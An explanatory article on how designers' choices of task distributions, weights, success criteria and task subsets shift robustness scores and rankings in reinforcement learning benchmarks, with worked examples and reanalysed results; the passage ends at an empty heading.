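# How hand-designed task distributions bias robustness scores in reinforcement learning benchmarks

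## What a robustness score measures

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. Researchers compare RL methods on benchmarks, which are shared sets of tasks with a common scoring procedure. A robustness benchmark tests programs under varied conditions. For example, a simulated robot may carry a heavier load or walk on a slicker floor than in training, or a maze-solving program may face new mazes. People choose these conditions and decide how much each one counts. A robustness score therefore depends on both the trained program and those choices, and two reasonable sets of choices can rank different programs first.

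### Policies, episodes and levels

The learner is the *agent*, and whatever it acts on is its *environment*. At each step the agent observes the environment and takes an action. The environment then changes and yields a *reward*, a number that the task's author has attached to that outcome. An *episode* is one run from a starting state to an end point. The *return* is the total reward over an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less:

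$$G=\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the last step, and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. A *policy* $\pi$ is the agent's rule for choosing actions from what it observes. Training is a search for a policy with a high expected return. The return is treated as an expectation because the same policy can do well in one episode and badly in the next. Starting positions differ, and both the world and the policy may involve chance.

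A *task* is one complete problem: a world, its dynamics (how the world responds to actions), a goal and a reward. Outside the laboratory, tasks come in families. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot cook, which finds a different layout and different appliances in every kitchen.

Researchers describe a family of tasks as an environment with free parameters, $\theta$. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a navigation problem whose free parameters are the positions of the obstacles. Fixing every position gives one maze. Each setting of the parameters is a *level*, whether it is a maze, a stretch of terrain or a robot with a particular body mass. The parameter can also be the seed number of a level generator. *A Survey of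 Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) treats all of these as a "context", which changes only between episodes.

For years, researchers using the standard RL benchmarks tested a policy in the same environment where it had trained, whether that was an Atari game or a simulated robot in the physics simulator MuJoCo. *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* (Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues, 2011) explained why this proves little. On Mountain Car, a task in which an underpowered car must rock its way up a hill, an agent with the optimal policy written in beforehand would beat every agent that learns. The paper proposed drawing test environments from a distribution instead. Procgen, a suite of games with generated levels, made a version of this routine. Its standard protocol is to train on 200 levels and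 test on the full range the generator can produce. For simulated robots the equivalent is a parameter sweep, in which researchers train a policy under one set of physics and test it under many others. *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues, 2019) compared algorithms this way and found that the one with the best training return was not the best choice for changed conditions. Sweeps have since grown. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) evaluates algorithms under 273 perturbation settings, and *OmniPiano* (2026), a benchmark of piano playing with simulated hands, varies gravity, the friction between fingertip and key, and the starting pose of each hand.

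### The score as a weighted sum

Suppose a benchmark records only whether each episode ends in success. Its score for a policy $\pi$ is then

$$S(\pi)=\sum_{\theta\in\Theta}w(\theta)\,p_\pi(\theta),\qquad \sum_{\theta\in\Theta}w(\theta)=1$$

where $\Theta$ is the set of levels that can come up, $w(\theta)$ is the probability of level $\theta$, and $p_\pi(\theta)$ is the policy's success rate on it. The set together with its probabilities is the *task distribution*. When parameters vary continuously the sum becomes an integral, which evaluators approximate with a grid or a random sample.

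The *designer*, meaning whoever fixes the tasks, parameters, ranges and weights of a benchmark, makes three choices in this formula. The choice of $\Theta$ determines which levels are possible. These levels are the *support* of the distribution, and all others have zero weight. In the main comparison by Chen and colleagues, for instance, a simulated two-legged runner named HalfCheetah faces gravity between 0.6 and 1.4 times normal. How it would run at twice normal gravity doesn't affect its score, and a good score isn't evidence that it would run well there. For this reason, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, want robustness claims to specify which changes the evaluation covered. The choice of whole environments matters in the same way. Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *JumpStart Your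 Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, found that different subsets of one large suite gave conflicting rankings of algorithms.

A robustness score also depends on how its designer weights the environments. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, write an algorithm's overall score as a weighted sum over environments and point out that an algorithm can rank first simply because the weighting favoured it. Equal weights don't remove the problem, since the designer still decides what gets an equal share. Chen and colleagues average over the settings of each varied factor, then over the factors in a task, then over tasks. HalfCheetah has three factors with eight settings each, so one setting makes up 1/24 of the task's score. A robot arm that reaches for a target has two factors with four settings each, so one setting makes up 1/8. Each arm setting thus counts three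 times as much as each HalfCheetah setting, even though a reader could fairly call this equal weighting.

The remaining choice is what counts as success, which can change scores greatly. In another experiment from the same benchmark, a robot arm has to pull a drawer open by more than 0.30 metres. Two training methods, DR-PPO and SPiDR-PPO, both reach 99.6% on that criterion. The benchmark also tracks how much the arm strains its joints past their limits. SPiDR-PPO keeps this strain within the allowed amount in 84% of episodes and DR-PPO in none. If success also required staying within that amount, DR-PPO would score zero instead of tying with SPiDR-PPO.

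Benchmarks that average returns instead of success rates also make this choice, but less visibly, through the scale of the reward. Mountain Car gives −1 per step, but as Whiteson and colleagues observe, it could just as well give −1000. The best policy would be the same, but Mountain Car would dominate an average over several environments. Most benchmarks therefore rescale returns against reference scores before averaging, and the designer must choose those scores too.

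### Four readings of "robust"

Papers attach the word "robust" to at least four different quantities, all of which use the same success rates $p_\pi(\theta)$.

The most common is the **average over a distribution**, which is the weighted sum from above written as an expectation:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim w}\left[p_\pi(\theta)\right]$$

It suits a user who knows roughly how often each condition will arise and for whom all failures cost about the same.

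**Success on a held-out set** is a plain mean over a set $H$ of levels that the designer kept out of training:

$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{\theta\in H}p_\pi(\theta)$$

A score on held-out levels is useful for catching memorisation, because a policy that has only memorised the training levels will do badly on new ones. Researchers often report the *generalisation gap* beside it, which *How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning* (2023) estimates as the mean result on training levels minus the mean result on held-out levels. A small gap is weak evidence by itself because, as Kirk and colleagues note, a policy that acts at random has a gap of about zero. If the held-out levels come from the same generator as the training levels, the held-out score only estimates the policy's average result over that generator's levels, weighted by how often the generator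 produces each one.

The **worst case** drops the weights altogether:

$$\min_{\theta\in\Theta}p_\pi(\theta)$$

Worst-case performance is the appropriate score for uses where a single bad condition is unacceptable. It is also the classical meaning of robustness in RL theory. *RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) defines robust RL as the search for the policy with the best worst-case performance over a set of possible dynamics. This score ignores how levels are weighted and depends only on which levels $\Theta$ includes. Adding a level can lower the worst case but never raise it, and one impossible level reduces every policy's score to zero. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is a less strict measure that averages success over a given percentage of the worst levels.

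**Worst-case regret** deals with the impossible level. Regret is the best result achievable on a level minus the result the policy gets there, so the quantity is

$$\max_{\theta\in\Theta}\left[p^{*}(\theta)-p_\pi(\theta)\right]$$

where $p^{*}(\theta)$ is the success rate of the best possible policy on that level, and lower is better. It suits a set of levels that may include some nobody could solve, since regret on those is zero. The difficulty is that $p^{*}$ is usually unknown. Dennis and colleagues, who use regret to choose training levels, train a second agent and take its result as a stand-in.

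The same authors trace three of these readings to rules from decision theory for choosing when probabilities are unknown. Averaging with equal weights follows Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, taking the worst case follows Wald's maximin rule, and using worst-case regret follows Savage's minimax regret rule. The rules reflect different attitudes to ignorance, so experiments on the policies can't determine which one a benchmark should use.

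### Two policies on three terrains

This invented example shows how much the readings can differ. Two policies control the same walking robot on flat, sloped and gapped ground. For the regret row, we assume that no policy could do better on each terrain than the better of these two.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Success on flat ground | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Success on sloped ground | 0.80 | 0.75 |
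| Success on gapped ground | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Average, weights 60/35/5 | **0.86** | 0.83 |
| Average, equal weights | 0.65 | **0.75** |
| Worst case | 0.20 | **0.60** |
| Worst-case regret (lower is better) | 0.40 | **0.05** |

The same two policies, A and B, rank differently depending on how their scores on each terrain are combined. With 60% flat, 35% sloped and 5% gapped ground, A leads 0.86 to 0.83. With equal weights, B leads 0.75 to 0.65, and in the worst case B leads 0.60 to 0.20.

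A scores 0.05 higher on flat and sloped ground and 0.40 lower on gaps, so if gaps have weight $g$, A's lead is $0.05(1-g)-0.40g$. The lead is zero at $g=1/9$, or about 11%, so a designer who guesses 5% and one who guesses 15% will recommend different policies. Either guess might be reasonable for a robot that has not yet left the laboratory.

Testing on held-out levels may not reveal the weakness on gaps, which is the only one that separates the two policies. If an evaluator draws 20 test levels at the 60/35/5 weights, the chance that none has a gap is $0.95^{20}$, about 36%.

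Something similar happens with real algorithms. Zouitine and colleagues trained policies for five simulated robots and tested them on a grid of physical parameters such as friction and body mass. They scaled the results so that TD3, a standard algorithm with no robustness training, scores 0 and M2TD3, a variant that trains against the least favourable parameters, scores 1. Domain randomisation, which trains on parameters drawn at random from fixed ranges, scored 1.68 on the average over the grid and 0.52 on the worst case. The ranking of the two methods therefore depends on which measure is used, even though the policies and the grid are the same. Domain randomisation has the higher average on all five robots, but the worst-case scores vary so much between training runs that M2TD3's lead there is uncertain. Still, one would expect this pattern, because each method scores higher on the quantity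 it was built to optimise.

### Bias relative to a target

"Bias" here means a gap between the score and the quantity that the reader takes it for:

$$\text{bias}(\pi)=S(\pi)-Q(\pi)$$

where $Q(\pi)$ is that other quantity, the target. Take the 60/35/5 score from the example. For a delivery company whose routes really are 5% gapped ground, the target and the score coincide and the bias is zero. For a rescue team that expects the three terrains equally often, the score is 0.21 too high for A and 0.08 too high for B. Had it been too high by the same amount for both, the ranking would have survived. The difference of 0.13 is larger than A's lead of 0.03, and so the rescue team would buy the wrong robot.

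A task distribution is therefore biased only relative to a choice of $Q(\pi)$. Bias also differs from random error, because running more episodes makes the estimate of $S(\pi)$ more precise but doesn't change the difference between $S(\pi)$ and $Q(\pi)$.

Whiteson and colleagues use "target distribution" for the range of conditions that an experiment is meant to represent. They call an agent fit if it specialises in the target, and overfit if it specialises in the test at the target's expense. They also consider designers who do not know the target well. Someone who trains a helicopter to hover may have only limited information about typical winds, so an agent can excel in the benchmark's wind and do poorly in the real one. A score can be biased even when nobody has tuned anything to the test, because the weights the designer gives to conditions differ from how often those conditions occur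 in the world.

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of problems in AI evaluation, reports that many benchmarks don't clearly define what they claim to measure, which makes it impossible to tell whether they succeed. Readers then decide for themselves what a score measures, and the surrounding text may mislead them. Chen and colleagues introduce robust RL with the classical worst-case objective, but their main comparison uses an average over settings. When a policy's results vary across settings, the average is higher than the worst result, so a reader who mistakes the average for a worst-case score will overrate the policy.

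## Stating which changes a robustness claim covers

A designer can prevent many such misreadings by writing down the intended claim before choosing any levels. "This policy is robust" leaves open what changes, when it changes, by how much, and on which task. These details determine which levels belong in $\Theta$. If the designer leaves one vague, something else will determine it, such as which parameters are easy to adjust in the simulator.

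### Five places where a change can enter

Wibowo and colleagues start from a single step of interaction, with a state $s$, an observation $o$, an action $a$, a next state $s'$ and a reward $r$. The probability of the whole step is a product of five factors:

$$p(s,o,a,s',r)=p(s)\,p(o\mid s)\,p(a\mid s,o)\,p(s'\mid s,a)\,p(r\mid s,a,s')$$

At the start of an episode $p(s)$ is the distribution of starting states. After that, each state comes out of the step before it. Any change in conditions has to alter at least one of these factors. For a warehouse robot that carries parcels, the five kinds of change could look like this:

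| Where the change enters | Factor | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | $p(s)$ | The shelves stand in a new arrangement when the robot sets out |
| Observation | $p(o\mid s)$ | A knock has tilted the camera |
| Execution of the policy | $p(a\mid s,o)$ | Engineers round the policy's numbers to fit a cheaper chip, and it sometimes picks a different action |
| Dynamics | $p(s'\mid s,a)$ | The wheels slip on a wet floor |
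| Reward | $p(r\mid s,a,s')$ | The operator raises the penalty for a dropped parcel |

Execution covers only the hardware and software that run a given policy. Learning also alters which actions the agent picks, but Wibowo and colleagues don't count that as a shift. They also classify noise on a motor command under dynamics, because it changes how the world responds to an action the policy has already chosen.

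Reward changes are a special case because a policy that has stopped learning doesn't use the reward, so a new reward rule changes its score but not its behaviour. Chen and colleagues therefore apply reward changes during training and test the resulting policies on the ordinary task.

Other benchmarks group changes differently. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) offers more than sixty tasks and three "disruptors", which act on observations (including the observed reward), actions, and the environment. Chen and colleagues use six sources of change: dynamics, observations, actions, rewards or costs, latency (delays in sensing or acting), and semantics (the look of the scene or the position of the goal). Motor noise is therefore a dynamics change in one scheme and an action change in the other two.

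Colour changes are harder to classify. Wibowo and colleagues count a repainted wall as a new starting state, since the scene differs and the camera works as before. Chen and colleagues treat colour as acting mainly through the observation. Wibowo and colleagues sorted eleven published studies, chosen as illustrations, and found that none tested a change in observation or in policy execution. The finding about observation depends on their convention, because at least two of the eleven changed background colours or lighting, which Chen and colleagues' convention would count as observation tests. A claim is safer if it names what changed as well as the category.

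A tester also can't always recover the list of changes afterwards from the robot's data. Suppose a robot starts on the left side of a room in 70% of episodes. Later it starts there in only 30%, and someone has also mirrored the camera image. The first image shows the left side in 70% of episodes both times, so it reveals neither change, and the difference appears only when the robot moves.

### Before deployment or during it

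When a change occurs before deployment, a policy trained under one set of conditions is used under another. The usual test freezes the policy and measures how well it performs without further learning. A change during deployment happens while the agent is acting, and often still learning, so the speed of recovery matters too. Both kinds of change can occur together.

Obstacle movement counts as a change in this sense only when the rule behind it changes, for example when obstacles that moved one cell per step start to move two. If they always move one cell per step by a fixed rule, the agent faces one constant set of dynamics.

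Wibowo and colleagues trained three standard RL algorithms, DQN, A2C and PPO, in a 30-by-30 grid world with ten obstacles and one target. After 250 episodes, they altered one of the five factors and let learning continue for another 150. In the dynamics test, obstacles that had stood still began to move. DQN's success rate averaged 96% just before the change and was back at 91% by the end, while PPO's went from 73% to 40%. In the observation test, which displaced the agent's view by one cell in each direction, DQN ended at 61% and PPO at 90%. An evaluation with only one of these changes would therefore have favoured DQN or PPO depending on which change it used. Results varied a lot across the five runs per condition, so the smaller differences in the experiment mean little.

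The paper also reports an "immediate impact" for each change, which is the difference in success rate between the last episode before the change and the first one after it. None of these values exceeds 0.02, because the success rate is a moving average over 50 episodes and a single episode can't move it by more than that. The sharp falls appear only later in the curves. A claim about changes during deployment therefore has to give the time window as well as the moment of the change.

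### The best method depends on the kind and severity of change

To study changes that occur before deployment, Wibowo and colleagues reanalysed results from two existing benchmarks. One of them, *RL-ViGen* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2023), tests policies that act on camera images. Each policy trains in one fixed scene and is then tested in new ones without further training. The tests vary appearance, lighting, camera view, scene layout and the robot's body, across tasks from driving to indoor navigation.

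The results are clearest for the Adroit tasks, in which a simulated hand opens a door, hammers a nail and turns a pen. Each cell below shows the success rate in per cent, followed by the drop relative to training.

| Method | Training | Colour, easy | Colour, hard | Moving video, easy | Moving video, hard | Camera, easy | Camera, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGQN | 89 | 62 (30%) | 32 (64%) | **66** (26%) | 32 (64%) | **73** (18%) | **51** (43%) |
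| PIE-G | 86 | **65** (24%) | **60** (30%) | **66** (23%) | **56** (35%) | 71 (17%) | 16 (81%) |
| SRM | 67 | 59 (12%) | 37 (45%) | 50 (25%) | 34 (49%) | 61 (9%) | 13 (81%) |
| VRL3 | 90 | 0 (100%) | 0 (100%) | 0 (100%) | 1 (99%) | 61 (32%) | 22 (76%) |

Bold marks the highest success rate in each column. SVEA and CURL lead in none. PIE-G builds on a network pretrained on a large collection of photographs. Its success rate barely falls when colour changes go from easy to hard, but under camera changes it drops from 71% to 16%. SGQN, which learns which pixels matter for a decision, is the only method that still works reasonably well after a large change of camera. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to a better representation of where objects are. VRL3 has the best training result but fails almost completely once colours change.

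Even within one kind of change, a comparison between methods can depend on how severe the change is. SGQN and PIE-G are two points apart under easy camera changes and 35 points apart under hard ones. A designer who tested only the easy changes would see no reason to prefer either method.

The best method also depends on whether one compares success rates or losses. SRM has the smallest loss under easy colour changes, 12%, but it started from a success rate of 67% and still succeeds less often than PIE-G. A small loss can also be misleading in the same benchmark's driving test. DrQ lost at most 58% of its training return under new weather or new road layouts, the smallest maximum loss among seven methods. But its training return was 38, while five of the others earned about 90. Yuan and colleagues suspect that DrQ chooses much the same actions whatever the image shows, which would explain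 why changes such as rain affect it less.

The losses are approximate because Wibowo and colleagues had no matched test scores from the unchanged scenes. Instead, they read the training values off published learning curves with a digitising tool and averaged the last tenth of training. Under easy video changes, PIE-G's loss is 23.3% and SRM's is 25.4%. If SRM's training value were 65 instead of 67, its loss would be 23.1%, lower than PIE-G's. The large gaps in the table would remain even with errors of that size, and the success rates under changed conditions don't depend on the digitised curves.

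A robustness claim needs to name the specific change as well as the component it affects. In the driving test, weather and road layout both count as changes to the starting state, but SRM lost about 3% of its return in easy weather and 86% on the new roads.

### Equal noise settings are not equal difficulty

The other benchmark in the reanalysis is Robust Gymnasium. Gu and colleagues trained PPO without noise on HalfCheetah, a simulated runner, then tested it with Gaussian noise added to either its observations or its actions. They also trained policies with noisy rewards and tested them without noise.

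| Where the noise enters | Return at 0.10 | Change | Return at 0.15 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observations, in testing | 901 | −84% | 616 | −89% |
| Actions, in testing | 3790 | −34% | 3072 | −47% |
| Rewards, in training | 6812 | +18% | 6351 | +10% |

The return without noise was 5751, so "noise of 0.10" can mean a loss of 84%, a loss of 34% or a gain of 18%. The gain comes from comparing policies that were trained differently, so it doesn't measure how a disturbance affects a single policy.

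Wibowo and colleagues caution that these results don't show that HalfCheetah policies are more fragile to bad sensors than to bad motors, because the noise's standard deviation of 0.10 is in whatever units each signal uses. HalfCheetah's six action commands run from −1 to 1, so noise of 0.10 is a twentieth of their range. Its 17 observations mix angles and speeds with quite different spreads. If one reading normally varies by 0.2 and another by 5, the same noise is half the usual variation of the first and a fiftieth of that of the second.

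Chen and colleagues offer an option that scales the noise to each reading:

$$\sigma_i=c\,\hat\sigma_i$$

Here $\hat\sigma_i$ is the normal spread of reading $i$ and $c$ is the chosen severity. With $c=0.10$, the two readings above would get noise of 0.02 and 0.5. This scaling makes noise levels comparable across sensors, but not between sensors and motors. Sensor noise passes through the policy, which may react strongly to a small error, while motor noise acts directly on the body, whose inertia smooths out some of it.

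The shape of the noise also matters. Chen and colleagues' tests include Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 and uniform noise between −0.10 and 0.10. The uniform noise has a standard deviation of only about 0.058, so two papers could both report "noise of 0.10" for quite different amounts of noise.

### What a broad comparison adds

RobustRLlib, which Chen and colleagues released in October 2026, includes 17 robust algorithms and six standard ones. Each algorithm trains by its own procedure, and the evaluators then freeze its policy and test it. The main comparison covers 20 algorithms and 220 settings, with the settings grouped into four levels by how far they are from normal conditions. Scores are scaled so that 0 and 100 correspond to fixed reference results for each task.

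The robust methods outscore the standard ones by an average of 10.3 points at the mildest level and 5.1 at the most severe, where both groups score much worse. The claim "more robust than standard methods" is therefore true at every level, but the advantage is smallest at the most severe level, where a user would need it most.

Part of the lead also comes from things other than robustness training. Three of the methods learn from recorded data using a generative model of the environment. They beat the standard group by 9.8 points but beat IQL, the algorithm they all build on, by only 2.5 points, with an uncertainty interval that includes zero. The mildest test level also isn't new to every method. On HalfCheetah and two other simulated robots, one version of domain randomisation trained with gravity, body shape and motor strength between 0.9 and 1.1 times normal, and the mildest tests use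 exactly 0.9 and 1.1.

The change a method is designed to handle did not reliably predict where it does best. Chen and colleagues ran a finer set of tests on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, changing observations, actions, dynamics and timing separately. Among methods that learn by interacting with the environment, DR-SAC, which uses domain randomisation to prepare for changed dynamics, led on dynamics and also on delayed actions. ATLA-SA-PPO, which trains against an adversary that distorts its observations, led on observation changes and also on action changes. Other methods aimed at the same changes did not lead. Among methods that learn from recorded data, the leader varied with the type of change. Because these results come mostly from one robot, a designer should treat a method's intended strength as a hypothesis to test.

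Passing tests of single changes also doesn't justify a claim about combinations. Chen and colleagues tested two strong algorithms, ATLA-SA-PPO and a method for recorded data called RORL, under several changes, separately and together. For Hopper, the changes were altered friction, mass and motor strength, pushes to the torso, noisy motors, and actions delayed by one or two control steps of 8 milliseconds each. Changed dynamics lowered the score most, but delay alone lowered it by about two thirds, because a late correction makes a hopping robot fall over. For an arm that pushes an object, moving the goal lowered the score by about a quarter. All the changes together lowered scores more than any single one, and both algorithms fell below half their normal score.

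The contrast between sources is even sharper for a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Chen and colleagues adapted one such model, π0.5, to a task in which two arms insert a battery into a computer mouse. They measured performance by how closely the arms followed a recorded demonstration, not by whether they inserted the battery. The model kept 95% of its normal performance at the largest gravity change tested, but only 33% at the strongest image blur. That blur altered the images by only 13%, while a brightness change altered them about seven times as much and barely lowered performance, so the amount of change in the input is also a poor measure of difficulty.

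### Writing the claim

RobustRLlib describes each perturbation with seven fields, which make a good checklist for a written claim. The *source* is where the change enters, and the *factor* is the quantity that changes, such as gravity or one sensor's reading. The *mode* is how the change is produced, which can be a random draw, a fixed value, an adversary's choice, or a course over time. The *magnitude* is how far the change is from normal, ideally given beside a measured value. In the battery task, for example, the delay recorded in the real robot's logs was 83 milliseconds, which is at the second of the four test levels.

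Authors are more likely to leave out the remaining fields. The *resampling rule* specifies how often a random value changes. Sensor noise that changes at every step partly averages out, whereas a constant error of the same size pushes the robot in one direction for the whole episode. The *schedule* specifies how the magnitude of a change varies over time. One of the Hopper tests sets motor strength to 80% for the whole episode. Another lowers it evenly from 100% to 80% over 1,000 steps, so a robot that falls at step 200 has never had less than 96% strength. The *seed* fixes the random draws so that others can repeat them.

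Here is a claim as a paper might carelessly put it:

> The policy is robust to sensor noise and motor wear.

A reader could take this to cover a miscalibrated sensor, a dead motor, both faults together, or another robot altogether. Filling in the fields removes most of the doubt:

| Field | Sensor noise | Motor wear |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Observation | Dynamics |
| Factor | All 11 of Hopper's readings | Strength of all motors |
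| Mode | Random, Gaussian | Change over time |
| Magnitude | Standard deviation of 10% of each reading's normal spread | From 100% down to 80% of normal |
| Resampling rule | New draw at every step | No random draws |
| Schedule | Constant | Even decline over 1,000 steps |
| Seed | 0 to 19, one per episode | Not needed |

The fields leave out the task, the training conditions, the measure of success and whether the policy keeps learning, so the text has to supply them. With invented results, the better claim reads:

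> PPO policies for the simulated robot Hopper were trained without disturbances and not updated during testing. They kept 71% of their undisturbed return when fresh Gaussian noise was added to all 11 sensor readings at every step. The noise had a standard deviation of 10% of each reading's normal spread. They kept 88% when motor strength instead fell evenly from 100% to 80% over 1,000 steps. Both figures are means over five training runs with 20 test episodes each. The tests did not combine the two changes or cover stronger noise, constant sensor error, delay or other robots.

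## Choosing the tasks

Wording a claim about Hopper carefully does not justify choosing Hopper as a test. Designers can rarely draw tasks at random from the situations a policy will meet, because nobody has a list of those situations. They instead pick tasks for practical reasons, and each reason rests on an assumption that affects what the score means.

| Reason for picking a task | What it assumes | How that can fail |
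|---|---|---|
| It already exists, for instance as a commercial game | Its makers had no stake in any RL method, so it is neutral | They made it to entertain people, which favours some kinds of challenge |
| Current agents can partly solve it | A task that everyone fails or everyone solves can't separate methods | "Current agents" means a few particular methods, and the tasks that suit them stay in |
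| It is cheap to simulate | Speed is unrelated to the skill under test | Fast simulations tend to have few objects, simple contacts and clean images |
| People find it meaningful | Success requires the skill that people associate with the task | The policy finds another way to succeed |
| It comes from real use | The records match the place and time of use | They cover some places and users better than others |

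Most benchmarks combine several of these reasons.

### Borrowed games and their subsets

The Atari suite is the best-known set of borrowed tasks. In *The Arcade Learning Environment*, Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2013) released software that lets a program play games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. They wanted tasks from independent makers so that an experimenter's preferences wouldn't shape them. They used five games to develop and tune their methods. For the test set, they started with the 381 games listed on Wikipedia and kept the 123 that had their own page and a single-player mode, ran in the emulator, and were neither prototypes nor adult-themed. They then drew 50 at random.

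Few RL benchmarks have sampled their tasks as carefully, but this sample still comes only from well-known games for one old console, the Atari 2600. Zhang, Wu and Pineau (2018) point out in *Natural Environment Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning* that the code for some of these games takes up less than 100 kilobytes and that the game state evolves without randomness. A good average score on the suite supports a claim about games of this kind, but a claim about robots or general ability needs further argument.

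Many papers also use only part of the suite. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) found that choosing different tasks could significantly change the relative performance of the same methods across several widely used machine learning benchmarks. Omi and colleagues encountered the same problem in RL when subsets of one suite gave conflicting rankings.

A subset can be especially misleading if the designer picks it by looking at results. *Model Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues, 2020) introduced a smaller test, now known as Atari 100K, in which an agent gets only 100,000 interactions with each game. The paper used 26 games on which either its own method or Rainbow, a strong existing one, had done better than random play within that limit. Filtering is sensible because a game on which every method scores zero takes up computing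 time without showing any difference between methods, but this filter is based on the results of only two methods.

Selecting tasks can reverse the ranking of two methods, even when every selected task is a fair test by itself. In a hypothetical benchmark of ten games, an established method solves games 1 to 5 and a new method solves games 4 to 10, so the new method leads by 7 to 5. If a designer keeps only the games that the established method solves, the established method leads by 5 to 2.

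### The training budget is part of the design

Korkmaz (2026), in *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms*, criticises the choice of the 26 Atari 100K games as selection bias. Korkmaz's own low-data experiments use the same games, so they can't show how much that choice changed the ranking. They do show the effect of another choice, how long each agent may train.

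For years, Atari experiments usually used 200 million frames per game. Korkmaz instead ran seven well-known algorithms with 100,000 interactions. In the table, a score of 0 matches random play and 100 matches a human reference player.

| Algorithm | Median over games | Mean over games | 20th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dueling | **23.0** | 29.2 | **7.6** |
| C51 | 9.4 | 31.1 | 2.7 |
| Double-Q | 9.2 | **31.7** | 3.4 |
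| Prioritised replay | 8.4 | 27.9 | 2.7 |
| QRDQN | 8.2 | 21.7 | 1.9 |
| IQN | 5.3 | 20.5 | 0.9 |
| DQN | 4.8 | 15.4 | 0.3 |

Dueling is a simple design from 2016 that separately estimates how good a situation is and how much each action adds to it. C51, QRDQN and IQN are newer and learn the whole spread of possible returns instead of only the average. They do better than dueling when training is long, but with little data, dueling's median is more than twice as high as any of theirs.

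Researchers who developed methods for the budget of 100,000 interactions mostly compared them with relatives of Rainbow, which also learns the spread of returns. Korkmaz argues that they assumed the best method at 200 million frames would also be the best at 100,000 interactions. DrQ adds altered copies of the images to dueling's training data. The DrQ paper reported an 82% gain over one relative of Rainbow, but Korkmaz puts DrQ's gain over plain dueling at only 11%. Dueling outperforms a later re-implementation of DrQ by 15%.

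The effect is less pronounced in the table's means, where Double-Q and C51 are both slightly above dueling, by gaps about the size of the uncertainty. Dueling scores better on the typical game and on the hard ones, while the other two methods' averages depend more on a few games. The evidence that the budget changes the ranking therefore depends partly on the choice of summary statistic.

Korkmaz also explains why such a reversal can happen, using a known result for methods that estimate values as a weighted sum of $d$ features. The result concerns the total reward lost during learning, compared with playing optimally from the start. Over $K$ episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms, this loss grows like

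$$d\sqrt{K}+\sqrt{d}\,\mathcal{I}K$$

where $\mathcal{I}$ measures how badly the features fit the problem. The first term is the cost of learning many weights, and the second is the cost of a model too crude to be right. Suppose a small model has $d=10$ and $\mathcal{I}=0.05$, and a large one has $d=100$ and $\mathcal{I}=0.001$. After 10,000 episodes the small model has lost about 2,600 and the large one 10,100. After a million episodes the figures are about 168,000 and 110,000. The lines cross near 370,000 episodes, so an evaluator who stops before that point will recommend the small model. The theory covers a simplified setting and its hardest cases, so it shows that a reversal is possible and doesn't settle what caused the one on Atari.

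### Tasks built for the purpose

Designers who build their own tasks can target a particular skill, but they also decide how closely the test tasks resemble the training tasks. Yu, Quillen and colleagues (2019) built *Meta-World*, a set of 50 tasks for one simulated robot arm, such as opening a drawer or pressing a button. Earlier tests of quick adaptation often varied little more than how fast or in which direction a simulated robot had to run. Yu and colleagues wanted more variety, but enough in common between tasks that practice on some would help with others. They also checked that SAC, a standard algorithm, could learn each task when trained on it alone.

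In Meta-World's ML10 protocol, an agent trains on ten tasks and then adapts to five new ones. The designers deliberately chose training tasks that resemble the test tasks. This is reasonable for a benchmark of adaptation, since practice with drawers wouldn't be expected to help with an unrelated problem. But it means a high score is evidence only about adapting to similar tasks. Each test task also makes up a fifth of the average, so replacing one can move the score by up to 20 percentage points.

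Tasks can also change while the benchmark keeps its name. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) found in *Meta-World+* that Meta-World had gone through many undocumented changes, including different reward functions, which made published results hard to compare. Their revision reproduces the older results and lets researchers assemble their own task sets. This makes it easier to study the effect of task selection, but it also makes it easier for each paper to use its own subset, so papers need to report both the version and the list of tasks with each result.

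The difference between training and test levels is larger in maze research on unsupervised environment design (UED). UED methods choose training levels automatically from a space that the designer supplies. In the experiments by Dennis and colleagues, a program makes the training mazes by scattering wall blocks over a small grid. The test mazes include human designs with regular rooms, corridors and labyrinths, and later UED papers kept using mazes of this kind. Using them relies on the assumption that a maze that looks demanding to a person is also a good test for an agent. Because the test mazes were not sampled from a distribution, an agent's average score on them estimates its performance only on those particular mazes. For this reason, some researchers now prefer large random samples.

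A DeepMind team used both kinds of test in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021). Its agents trained in XLand, a simulated 3D world where a program generates landscapes and games. Each game combines simple conditions, such as standing near a yellow sphere or staying out of an opponent's sight. The team tested the agents on generated games held out of training and on games that people had written, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag. Results on the human-written games are easier to interpret because a reader knows roughly what a game like hide-and-seek demands. But a familiar name can mislead, since an agent might win at hide-and-seek without hiding, and only watching it play would reveal that.

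### ARC-AGI-3

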